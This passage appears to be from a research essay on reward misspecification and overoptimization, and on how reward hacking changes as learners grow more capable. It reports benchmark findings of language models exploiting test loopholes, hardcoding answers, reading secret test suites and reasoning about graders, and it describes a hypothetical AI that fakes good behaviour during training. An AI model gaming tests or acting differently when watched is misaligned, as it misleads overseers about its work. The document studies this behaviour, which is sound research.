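They wanted to know how the highest achievable U depends on the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had not managed to describe with a clean formula. In their simplified model, the rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The gain in U is then at most

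σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. The data therefore cannot support more than picking the best of those, and the best of m normal draws is at most about √(2 log m) standard deviations above average.

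Past that point, extra KL divergence brings no gain. With ten times as much data, at most about 2.3 more nats are useful, which in best-of-n corresponds to ten times as many samples. This is an upper bound on U, so it explains why U stops rising but not why it falls.

The experiments fitted the predicted dependence on data well. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak U, but log M alone explained 99.0%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The difference was significant for the two larger reward models. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a calculated version of KL-penalized training that reweights the sampled responses. They did not train any policies or vary the policy's size.

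The fall also appears when U does not depend on another model's opinion. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on GSM8k, a set of math word problems with known answers, rose and then fell as standard best-of-n used more samples. A version that penalized unfamiliar responses kept improving. Whether more samples did harm therefore depended on how they were used, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' results on cautious selection.

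### Training newer models on faulty rewards

Training for longer can have the same effect as drawing more samples. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs. R was the fraction of tests passed in an incomplete set with known loopholes. For example, a program could pass a test by returning an object that Python treats as equal to everything. R rose to 0.86, while U, the fraction passed in the complete set of tests, peaked at 0.49 around step 100 and then fell to 0.12.

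Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that policy size made almost no difference to how much the policy exploited the reward. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions, and a fairly weak language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each answer against a checklist. At regular intervals, they took the checklist items that the policy had just started to get credit for, and counted an item as exploited if three stronger models all agreed that the answer did not satisfy it. The exploited share started near 39% at every size and climbed by about 25 percentage points.

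Changing the scorer mattered far more. With a stronger scorer, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak scorer peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger scorer was still improving at the end. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so they could have missed small differences between policy sizes.

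Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found less exploitation in larger models. Their Qwen3-VL models had to either answer a question about an image or refuse on safety grounds. One reward checked only the form of the answer and strongly favored refusing. After training on this reward, the models exploited it in 42.6% of answers at 2 billion parameters, 33.2% at 4 billion, 19.1% at 8 billion and 18.3% at 32 billion.

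Even so, 54.9% of the largest model's answers were worse than those it gave before this training. When the reward also checked for keywords from a reference answer, the 2-billion-parameter model's exploitation rate fell to 25.5%, below the 4-billion-parameter model's rate with the cruder reward. A larger Qwen3-VL model classified answers as exploitation, so these rates could reflect some of that model's systematic errors.

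Yao and colleagues also compared three algorithms on an extreme reward that gave 5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. RLOO exploited it in 67% to 68% of answers and GRPO in 48% to 53%. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion, so the algorithms' ranking depended on model size. At 2 billion parameters, GRPO was also the slowest to raise R. Since the best policy under this reward is to give the phrase every time, GRPO's apparent robustness at that size may be weaker optimization, which would be a disadvantage with a good reward.

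### Which kinds of strength matter

The evidence that more optimization leads to more exploitation is strongest for a single starting model. More samples or training steps against the same faulty reward lowered U in Riverraid, in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and in the newer experiments with math problems, programs and medical answers. The point at which U started to fall varied greatly with the quality of R. The early finding therefore still holds for models of up to 32 billion parameters, though the curves may not carry over to other methods.

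Model size has no consistent effect on how much a model exploits its reward. I think this is because a larger model is better both at exploiting a reward and at earning it honestly. Refusing every question takes no skill, so a larger model is little better at that exploit, but it has more good answers to give instead. Writing an object that compares equal to everything takes some knowledge of Python, and Beigi and colleagues observed larger models starting to reason explicitly about the tests and how to satisfy them. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) declines to infer any general effect of scale from the exploitation rates of different models.

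For best-of-n, the starting model matters only through how often it produces each response. If a larger model gave the over-rewarded response with a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.0001, best-of-n with 1,000 samples would pick it 63% of the time instead of 9.5%. If the larger model gave that response less often, best-of-n would pick it less often too. The comparisons of model size do not hold this starting probability fixed, so they cannot separate the effect of a larger network from the effect of what it learned earlier.

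Earlier training alone can greatly affect how often a model exploits a task. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a tool-use test of reward hacking in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the task 0.6% of the time, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning. The survey calls this result suggestive because it compares one pair of models on one benchmark. But the models are from the same family, and the difference between them is larger than some that Yao and colleagues found between model sizes.

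The effects of training steps and distance from the starting policy have not been separated either. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Adding a penalty slowed this growth but left U about the same at any given divergence, so it acted much like stopping training earlier. This suggests that within one algorithm, distance matters more than steps, but Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to the settings.

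## Is "misspecified" ill-defined unless the learner is named?

In Pan and colleagues' highway experiment, the same reward worked with small networks and failed with large ones. People who accept that result can still disagree about whether the reward was misspecified while only small networks were training on it, because researchers use "misspecified" in several ways.

### Four ways to use the word

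On the learner-free reading, a reward is misspecified if it does not match U in a given environment. On the relative reading, a reward is misspecified for a particular learner and training budget if training leads to poor behavior. One can also generalize over learners and call a reward misspecified if it fails with any learner in some class, does badly on average over the class, or would fail with an ideal optimizer. Or one can drop the word "misspecified" and report separately how closely the reward matches U, how useful it is for training, and how well it resists exploitation.

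The table applies these uses to the cleaning robot's two rewards. Uses based on behavior need a pass mark, which here is U = 6, the score for ordinary tidying.

| What "misspecified" means | R | S |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees with U about the best behavior | Misspecified | Not misspecified |
| Does not rank the behaviors as U does | Misspecified | Misspecified |
| Fails with the weak robot | Not misspecified | Misspecified |
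| Fails with the strong robot | Misspecified | Not misspecified |
| Fails with at least one of the two robots | Misspecified | Misspecified |
| Fails on average over the two robots | Misspecified (U = 5) | Misspecified (U = 4.5) |
| Fails with an ideal optimizer | Misspecified | Not misspecified |
| No single word | Wrong about the sensor, useful to the weak robot, exploitable | Right about the best behavior only, useful to the strong robot, not exploitable |

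The averages assume equal numbers of the two robots, and S would pass if enough of them were strong.

Whether a reward function counts as misspecified depends on the pass mark as much as on the learner. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out that theoretical work often compares an agent with the best possible one, which cannot separate a disappointing agent from a harmful one. It proposes comparing the agent with the baseline value, the value attained if nobody deploys an agent. If having no cleaning robot is as good as having an idle one, the baseline is a U of 0. The strong robot that covers its sensor scores 1, slightly better than no robot, so R passes with both robots.

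A robot can fall below the baseline without causing a catastrophe, for example by knocking over a vase. Marklund and colleagues therefore add a much lower reference point, the orthogonal value, which is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want. One example is an environment that jumps to a random state at every step. If the baseline were 0 and the orthogonal value −100, a robot that scored −5 would have undone a twentieth of the benefits people had built up.

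### Learners that ignore or minimize reward

Two odd learners show what can go wrong with the relative reading. The policy-gradient update multiplies the return by a learning rate α. If α is 0, the policy never moves from its starting point π₀, and

U(L(R, B)) = U(π₀) for every R

Whether a reward counts as misspecified then depends only on the robot's starting policy. A robot that starts at idle scores 0 whatever its reward, so every reward is misspecified for it, including U itself. If the robot starts at tidying fast, every reward passes, including −U.

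If α is negative, the learner minimizes its reward. A strong robot of this kind idles when its reward is U, because 0 is the lowest score available. It tidies fast when its reward is −U, because the lowest score is then −9. On the relative reading, U is misspecified for this robot and −U is the right reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define formal counterparts of both learners. They ask whether an observer can work out what a person wants from how the person behaves. A planner p is a function that turns a reward function into a policy. An "indifferent" planner turns every reward function into the same policy, and the negative of a planner is

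−p(R) = p(−R)

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, so behavior alone rules out no reward function. Preferring simple explanations does not help, because planners that ignore the reward are among the simplest. Also, if a planner p produces the behavior from a reward R, then the planner −p, which reverses the reward's sign before applying p, produces the same behavior from −R, and the two reversals add almost no complexity. The observer has to assume something about the planner that behavior cannot reveal.

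Unlike this observer, a reward designer can read the learner's code. But to decide whether a bad result is the fault of the reward or the learner, the designer still needs a standard for what a learner should do with a reward.

The minimizer also shows that the learner-free reading assumes higher numbers are better, because the best-policy test looks at policies that maximize the reward. Control engineers often use the opposite convention and define a cost function to minimize. The learner-free reading therefore needs a convention about what learners do with the numbers, but no information about how well they do it.

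### Counting only competent learners

The relativist can answer that nobody trains with a learning rate of 0, and can restrict the class to learners that work. Booth and colleagues do this, acknowledging that someone could pick an algorithm incapable of learning but assuming that every learner under consideration aims to maximize expected return and is generally capable of doing so.

The meaning of "capable" determines how far this brings back a learner-free standard. Suppose every learner in the class always finds a policy that maximizes R, and for each such policy, some learner in the class would find it. Then the reward leads to the best possible U with every learner exactly when every policy that maximizes R also maximizes U. This condition is the best-policy test, which doesn't refer to learners.

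Real learners fall short of the maximum, so suppose each one misses it by at most a fraction ε of the reward's range. Under S, such a robot must tidy fast with probability at least 1 − ε, so its U is at least 9(1 − ε), or 8.1 when ε is 0.1. Under R, covering the sensor is allowed however small ε is, so nobody can guarantee a U above 1. We can apply this standard without naming the learner, but we need a value for ε.

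It is unclear whether the weak robot belongs in such a class, because it earns 8 of a possible 10 with R but 0 of a possible 1 with S. If the relativist judges competence separately for each reward, the weak robot is excluded whenever S is tested, so S passes. But then failure to train could never count against any reward. If the relativist judges competence over many rewards, the weak robot may stay in the class, in which case S fails. The verdict on S then depends on which learners count as generally capable.

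Booth and colleagues kept A2C in their comparison even though it learned almost nothing from one of the rewards, which fits the broader idea of competence. With the restriction, a reward can therefore be judged without naming the learner when the concern is exploitation by near-perfect learners, but not when the concern is failure to train.

Booth and colleagues use a relative standard for overfitting and a learner-free standard for whether a reward encodes the task. They recommend that designers define the reward "twice", once as part of the problem and once as a setting of the algorithm.

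Ablation studies give a practical reason to score an algorithm by a measure separate from its reward. In these studies, researchers remove part of an algorithm to see whether that part was helping. If someone has tuned the reward to the complete algorithm, performance may drop only because the reward no longer suits what is left. A separate measure does not remove this problem, but it at least stops the tuned reward from also serving as the measure of success.

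Even Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning mixes the two roles. Sutton and Barto advise readers to use reward to communicate what they want achieved, not how, but Booth and colleagues point out that they also add an exploration bonus to the reward of one of the book's agents.

### Faults that no learner can reach

The learner-free reading works poorly for rewards whose only fault lies in behavior that no learner of interest will find. Suppose the cleaning robot can cover its sensor only after entering a 40-digit service code that nobody has given it. Some policy enters the right digits and maximizes R, so R fails the best-policy test. But a learner that tried a trillion codes a second for a billion years would have about one chance in 300 billion of finding the right one. For any learner that the designer could train, the fault makes practically no difference.

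If this reward counts as misspecified, so does almost every other reward. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, make a similar complaint about definitions of rationality. By one common definition, a chess program is rational if it eventually chooses the right move, even if it takes 10⁵⁰ times too long. They argue that a definition should pick out a property that designers can achieve and care about.

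Defenders of the learner-free reading can reply that the fault is real and that "misspecified" was never meant to measure how serious it is. The code might leak, or a later model of the robot might have an exposed sensor, and a designer who has recorded the fault can watch for such changes. This is a good reason to record faults, but if the term doesn't measure seriousness, calling a reward misspecified is not enough to reject it.

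Graded measures of fidelity run into the same problem through the choice of behaviors to compare. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* calls its alignment score the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the formula as

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs of behaviors that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the person.

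| Behaviors compared | R | S |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| All except covering the sensor | 1.00 | 0.82 |

S scores higher than R when the comparison includes the sensor trick and lower when it doesn't. The calculation involves no training, but someone who compares only the behaviors the weak robot can reach will still prefer the weak robot's reward.

### The context in which someone wrote the reward

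*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a reward function as evidence of what the designer wants rather than a definition of it. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice trains a robot to reach a target over dirt and grass. Her reward favors short routes and discourages driving on grass. She has forgotten that the robot may meet lava, so the reward for driving on lava is arbitrary.

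Alice's training environment contains no lava, so even a perfect learner would behave well there. Naming the environment where the robot will work would have exposed the fault in her reward function, but naming the learner would not have.

Their method starts from how a designer chooses a reward. A designer with objective U is more likely to write R if R leads to good behavior in the training environment M:

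P(R | U, M) ∝ exp(β · E[U(h)])

Here h is a run in M by an agent with reward R, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. The robot infers which objectives could explain the reward. An objective that penalizes lava and one that ignores it explain Alice's reward equally well, because both value dirt and grass the same way. The robot then plans for the worst case among the likely objectives, so it avoids the lava.

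Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of the test map was lava. Robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. The method worked less well when the reward depended on a classifier that had to sort lava into one of the familiar terrains. Its caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good.

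The formula requires a model of the agent that the designer expects to use, and the cleaning robot example shows how much that model matters. Suppose the designer can write only R or S. Before seeing which one the designer wrote, the robot assigns equal probability to the designer's objective being U and to it being exactly what R rewards. Let β be 1.

If the designer expected the weak robot, R would lead to tidying fast, which is worth 9 under one objective and 8 under the other. S would lead to idling, which is worth 0 under both. R is clearly the better choice under both objectives, so the probability that the designer's objective is U stays at about 50%. A strong robot that plans for the worst case will tidy fast, which is worth at least 8, instead of covering the sensor, which might be worth only 1.

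If the designer expected the strong robot and had objective U, they would almost certainly have written S. Choosing R is then strong evidence that the designer wants the sensor covered, and the probability of U falls to about 0.04%. The evidence R provides about the designer's objective therefore depends on which learner the designer expected, even if a different learner trains on R.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also contrast their work, in which the designer is limited and makes mistakes, with that of Singh and colleagues, who study limited agents. "Misspecified" is a natural word for Alice's reward, but less natural for the worm-eating bird's exploration bonus, which differs from U on purpose.

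### When the reward itself is unclear

Recent writing on AI alignment mostly treats the correctness of a reward as separate from what the learner does. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe systems that competently pursue the wrong goal in new situations "even when the specification is correct". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is rewarded if and only if it collects a coin, but may still learn some other goal. The paper uses "goal misspecification" only for training objectives that do not accurately capture people's intentions, and equates this with outer alignment failure. Inner misalignment is roughly the trained system's failure to pursue the objective it was trained on.

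This works for the coin because a program computes the reward in every situation. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote *Goal Misgeneralization*, has argued that the distinction becomes confused when people give the reward. He put two scenarios to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. In one, an AI system writes changes to software and gets a reward when a programmer accepts them. The programmers judge correctly throughout training. After deployment, the system forces people to spend their days accepting useless changes. The other is the same, except that the system had noticed it was in training and wrote useful changes only to win the programmers' trust.

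Most of the researchers called the first scenario outer misalignment, and almost all called the second inner misalignment. These answers are inconsistent, because the second scenario only adds information to the first.

According to Shah, nobody knows what reward the programmers "would have" given in situations that never arose in training. If the reward is a programmer's honest judgment of the code, it matches what the designers wanted and the system learned the wrong goal, but if it is whatever makes a programmer click "accept", the reward was wrong all along. The learner-free reading compares R with U, but here R has no settled value in the situations that matter, and naming the learner would not supply one.

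One response is to look only at the rewards the system actually received. *Outer vs inner misalignment* asks whether a failure was caused mainly by incorrect training rewards or by how the learner tends to generalize. On this account, rewards in the test environment are irrelevant because no training happens there. Shah considers this an improvement but doubts that most failures have a single root cause.

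Even the quality of the training rewards depends on the standard used to judge it. The feedback was good in both scenarios if it only had to approve useful code, but bad in the scenario with deception if the code also had to be written for the right reasons. Shah therefore advises against sorting every failure into one of the two categories. He prefers to ask directly about the quality of the feedback and the range of situations in training, which is close to replacing "misspecified" with several separate properties.

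### What is verbal and what is empirical

A term can depend on the learner and still be well defined. Salt dissolves in water but barely in oil, so chemists name the solvent and temperature when they state a solubility. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality is also relative, because an agent has it if its program is the best one its machine could run in its environment. Their definition is exact enough for them to prove theorems about it. They also construct programs that meet a weaker version of the standard under any time constraint, much as a designer might look for a reward that suits a class of learners.

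Leaving out the learner is riskier than leaving out some other details. The complexity of an object, measured by the length of the shortest program that produces it, depends on the programming language. As Armstrong and Mindermann note, switching languages changes complexity by at most a constant, though that constant can be very large. No such bound applies to switching learners, which can reverse the ranking of two rewards. There is also no default learner for readers to assume, as they assume water when no solvent is named.

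If "misspecified" means a mismatch with U, it is therefore well-defined without a learner, provided the speaker has specified the environment, the test and what the reward is outside training. If it means that training will go badly, it is incomplete until someone names the learner, the training budget and the pass mark.

The verbal part of the dispute disappears when people stop using the word "misspecified". Both sides accept that R gives more reward for covering the sensor than for tidying fast, and that the weak robot reaches a U of 9 when it trains on R. Calling R misspecified would not change a prediction about any robot. The choice of word can still influence what people try to fix. Calling S misspecified suggests rewriting it, while calling the weak robot incapable suggests replacing the robot, and which is better depends on the time and money each would take.

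The empirical part is how closely the properties go together in practice: whether faithful rewards usually train well, whether a reward that works with one learner usually works with the next, and how often learners find the faults in unfaithful rewards. The answers also affect which terms are convenient. Booth and colleagues found almost no agreement between most pairs of learners in how rewards ranked, so a claim that a reward trains well should name the learner that trained on it. If the rankings had been almost identical across learners, "a good reward for training" would rarely need to name one.

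## What a passed test says about a more capable learner

Naming the learner makes a judgment of a reward function precise, but developers keep replacing their learners with more capable ones and often want to keep the same reward function. Greater capability has two opposite effects on whether that reward function remains adequate.

### Outgrown aids and newly reachable faults

Designers include some parts of a reward only to help a limited learner, and those parts become less useful as the learner improves. R gives the cleaning robot 6 for ordinary tidying, and the weak robot needs that intermediate score to get from idling to tidying fast. The strong robot goes straight to tidying fast under S, so it doesn't need the intermediate score. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that no special reward helps in the limiting case, an unbounded agent.

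A more capable learner can also exploit faults in a reward that a weaker one could not, including incentives that helped the weaker learner but are no longer needed. The best reward for the worm-eating bird that saw only its own square mainly rewarded exploration. It gave more than three times as much reward for an action the bird had last taken two steps ago as for a worm. The limited bird ate well because wandering led it to worms. A bird that could find worms directly, and was good at pursuing its reward, would still put exploration ahead of food wherever the two conflicted.

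A learner can also discover a fault through experience alone. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) let language models play a series of games while remembering the earlier ones. The models often won and lost several games before they discovered an exploit, and then almost always used it again. A designer who had watched only the first game would usually have seen no exploit.

Capability makes both exploitation and honest work easier, so it doesn't necessarily increase exploitation. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which a model had to extract certain records from a large log file. Doing this honestly takes about eight tool calls, but OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them in two calls. Thaman also wrote harder versions of the tasks, which raised the typical honest solution from 12 tool calls to 23 without changing the exploits. All 13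 models exploited more often on the harder versions.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) found that, after reinforcement learning, each of its models cheated in a smaller share of the solutions that passed the visible tests on a harder set of programming problems than on an easier set. The highest share on the harder set was 14%. The paper's explanation is that the exploits were also harder to carry out. The two results are compatible if exploitation depends on how hard the exploit is for a given learner compared with the honest solution. A more capable learner finds both easier, so knowing only that a learner has improved isn't enough to predict whether it will exploit more or less.

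### What a pass leaves open

Suppose a reward R′ is identical to R except that it gives 1 instead of 10 for covering the dirt sensor. The weak robot takes the same steps under R and R′ and ends with a U of 9 under both. The strong robot gets a U of 1 under R and 9 under R′. Repeating the test with the weak robot, however many times, would not show the designer which of these two rewards the strong robot will receive.

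Language models seldom have such a firm boundary. A response that the reward model overrates is usually rare rather than impossible, and ruling out a rare response takes a lot of testing. If a designer checks 3,000 responses and finds none of a certain kind, the designer can be 95% confident only that the probability of that kind is below about 0.001. At that probability, best-of-1,000 would still pick such a response more often than not if the reward model gave it the highest score. To be equally confident that best-of-1,000 will pick one less than 1% of the time, the designer would need to check about 300,000 responses and find none. Even then, the result applies only to the language model that produced those responses.

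### Premises that would support the inference

A pass with one learner can support a prediction about a stronger one if a further premise connects them, such as that U changes smoothly as learners get stronger. Gao and colleagues' curve for best-of-n stayed accurate well beyond the data they had used to choose it. However, U dropped abruptly under some of the rewards Pan and colleagues studied, and nobody can check that a trend stays smooth beyond the range already tested.

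METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, stated a premise of this kind in its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had previously judged that further incremental development of models like GPT-5-Thinking was unlikely to create certain risks. It extended this judgment to the newer model because the model's capabilities were on trend and there were no risk-critical changes to its architecture, its training incentives or what it could access and do. METR was judging a model's risks rather than a reward, but the same conditions apply to judging a reward, because a trend is a poor guide once other parts of the learner have changed.

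METR measures capability by the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. It estimated 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. With an interval that wide, a model could be some way off the trend without anyone noticing.

Another possible premise is a limit on how far the new policy can be from a tested one. Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee relies on such a limit and holds however capable the learner is. But the distance must be measured from the policy the designer tested. Developers of language models usually limit the distance from the new model's starting policy, which can already be far from the tested one.

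The same KL limit can be much weaker for a more capable model if that model starts with a higher probability of giving a bad response. For example, a limit of 1.84 nats caps that probability at 26% if it starts at 0.01%, but at 55% if it starts at 1%.

The designer can also check the reward on the stronger learner's own outputs, which is the most direct approach. If the reward model scores those outputs accurately, the designer doesn't need a theory about how far the old test extends. But the stronger learner has to exist already, its outputs change as it trains, and people must be able to tell which of them are good.

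### One scoring rule and successive models

Fixed coding tests provide some evidence about what happens when the learner changes and the scoring rule does not. The test score corresponds to R and honest success to U. The models did not train on these scores, and the rewards they did train on are mostly secret and probably differ between models. The tests therefore show how models respond to an exploitable score, but not how training on it would change them.

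METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest case of a scoring rule that stopped working. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one example, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a secret test suite. Its detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested with the same basic software for running agents. The model's time horizon therefore depended mainly on how METR treated the cheating.

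| How METR treats cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached at least 16 hours, so GPT-5.6 Sol ranks below it under one rule and above it under the other two. The task suite also had few hard tasks left, with only five of its 228 tasks at 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust and notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect cheating rates.

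Thaman's benchmark, the source of the DeepSeek figures given earlier, compares more models. The table shows its results for two other developers.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 3.9% | 8.2% |
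| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Exploitation increased with each of these OpenAI models. Among the Anthropic models it increased and then fell to zero on standard tasks, even though the last two solved more tasks than their predecessors. A designer who extrapolated from each developer's first two models would have correctly predicted the trend for OpenAI but not for Anthropic.

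With this number of tasks, a model with a true exploit rate of up to 1.3% could easily have produced no exploits, and both models that produced none exploited some of the harder tasks. Neither model's increase is statistically significant by itself, but the pattern across all 13 models is. Thaman concludes that to provide meaningful assurance, tests must get harder as models improve.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) report a similar pattern on 154 programming problems where a model could copy the expected answers or edit the test files. They found no significant overall trend over time, but exploitation declined among Anthropic's reasoning models. They acknowledge that exploitation may have moved to harder tasks instead of disappearing. Nine of the problems had faulty tests that rejected some correct solutions. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, hardcoded answers in four of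 those nine but in only one of the other 145.

Anthropic has tested its models on coding problems that have no honest solution, with and without an instruction not to cheat. The figures below come from *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, and from the website All Things How.

| Model | No instruction | Instruction not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
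| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Without the instruction, Opus 4.7 cheated as often as Opus 4.6, but with it, Opus 4.7 cheated a third as often. Someone who ran only one of these tests would conclude either that nothing had changed or that the problem was mostly solved. All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, so they may come from as few as 40 attempts each. If so, the smaller differences could be chance.

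Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined those features. For a database, a visible test might check only whether the program can join two tables, while a hidden test checks whether it can join them, group the results and filter the groups. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as

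gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. More capable models had smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero. The gap's 90th percentile also rose about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, although program size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Because developers tend to give more capable models larger tasks, the gap could shrink on any fixed task but stay the same or grow on the work the models are actually given.

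This gap measures how far the visible score overstates quality, whatever the cause, so calling it reward hacking is questionable. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized answers to the visible tests, which is plainly exploitation. But an agent that honestly tries to write a database and fails to make its features work together also has a positive gap.

These tests count different things, so their rates do not form a single trend. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that researchers who report an exploitation rate also state whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code, how many independent runs they did, how they decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behavior continued after they closed the loophole.

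### Explanations for falling rates

The most encouraging explanation for a lower exploitation rate is that the developer trained the model not to exploit. Thaman attributes the low rates of the Claude 4.5 models to training in which reinforcement learning was only one part of a broader effort to make them safe and helpful. If that is right, the learner has improved but the scoring rule is as faulty as before, so the designer can rely on the score only with learners that have had similar training. The evidence is indirect, because developers don't release versions of a model that differ only in this part of the training.

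The model may also have learned to recognize tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model was much less likely than any earlier model to leave flawed code unreported, but also tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded, though the effects on its behavior appeared modest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 adds that the model does not always put such reasoning into words, and that its awareness of a grader increased during training and was lower in deployment. A model that behaves well partly because it expects a grader may behave differently without one.

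A model that does better on a test also may not behave better in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model had the best overall results so far on the company's automated audit of model behavior. Yet monitoring inside Anthropic found that the model occasionally tried to get around restrictions to finish a user's task. It did so in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, a rate comparable to Mythos 5's, although Mythos 5 had done worse on the audit.

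### Testing with a stronger optimizer

A designer who cannot rely on a trend can search for high rewards harder than the eventual learner will. With best-of-n, this means drawing more samples in the test than in use. Ten times as many samples take about ten times as much computing, and they still come from the current language model, so the designer learns little about responses that only a better model would produce.

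Kwa and colleagues avoided this limitation by searching for high-scoring text directly. Their method starts with a string of tokens and repeatedly changes some of them, using the reward model's gradients to choose which. It can therefore find text that no language model would write. They ran it on the reward model Starling 7B-alpha for about eight hours, using one graphics processor.

The highest-scoring text was so improbable that it hardly mattered. For a language model to produce it 1% of the time, the model's KL divergence from the starting policy would have to be 13.35 nats, about the same as the divergence from picking the best of 1.7 million responses. Even then, the average reward would rise by less than 0.03.

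A failure in such a test can therefore be as harmless as the cleaning robot's 40-digit code, and a designer could waste a lot of work fixing it. A pass doesn't prove that the reward function is adequate either, because the search tries only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. If the next learner will be the most capable in existence, the designer has no stronger learner to test with and can only use more samples, more training steps or a different kind of search.

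### Stopping early and limiting distance

Stopping early works if the designer knows when U is about to fall. That requires either measuring U during training or using a cautious rule, such as the one from Karwowski and colleagues, which gives up some of the achievable reward. The right stopping point also depends on the learner, so the designer can't reuse one found for an earlier learner.

Zhao and colleagues show why the reward alone is a poor signal. They recorded the gap at each step as the agents revised their programs. It never disappeared, and in several settings it grew later on, while the visible score was too close to its maximum to reveal the growth. Keeping whichever version had the best visible score didn't reliably help. It kept the typical gap flatter over time, but for Codex it produced the largest gap of any search method.

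Kwa and colleagues proved that limiting the KL divergence can fail when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³. To raise the average reward by about 10, a policy can make errors larger than t occur with probability 10/t and otherwise behave as before. This takes a KL divergence of 0.15 nats when t is 1,000, but only 0.0003 nats when t is a million, because the policy makes a more extreme error less often. If the chance of an error larger than t is instead e⁻ᵗ, a light tail, the same increase takes about 10 nats at either value of t.

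Kwa and colleagues' guarantee requires errors to be independent of U as well as light-tailed. If errors average zero for responses of every quality but vary widely only for mediocre ones, the highest scores will mostly go to mediocre responses with large positive errors, so selecting more strictly stops helping. Kwa and colleagues think that errors in real reward models do depend on quality. They suggest this is why U fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed.

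They also argue, without proof, that a fixed cap on KL divergence may do little good when errors are heavy-tailed. Once the reward is high, a policy at the cap can gain more by making its rare errors more extreme than by improving its ordinary responses.

Putting upper and lower limits on a reward rules out these extreme cases but can create a new fault. If a designer clips a stock-trading agent's reward, for example, the agent has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

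### Refreshing the reward and judging it again

Distance limits leave the faults in a reward and are meant to keep the learner away from them. The alternative is to repair the reward as the learner finds its faults, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do. Their repairs could be small, but the number of comparisons needed could rise quickly for language models, because in Aouad and colleagues' simplified model it has to grow in proportion to the number of samples.

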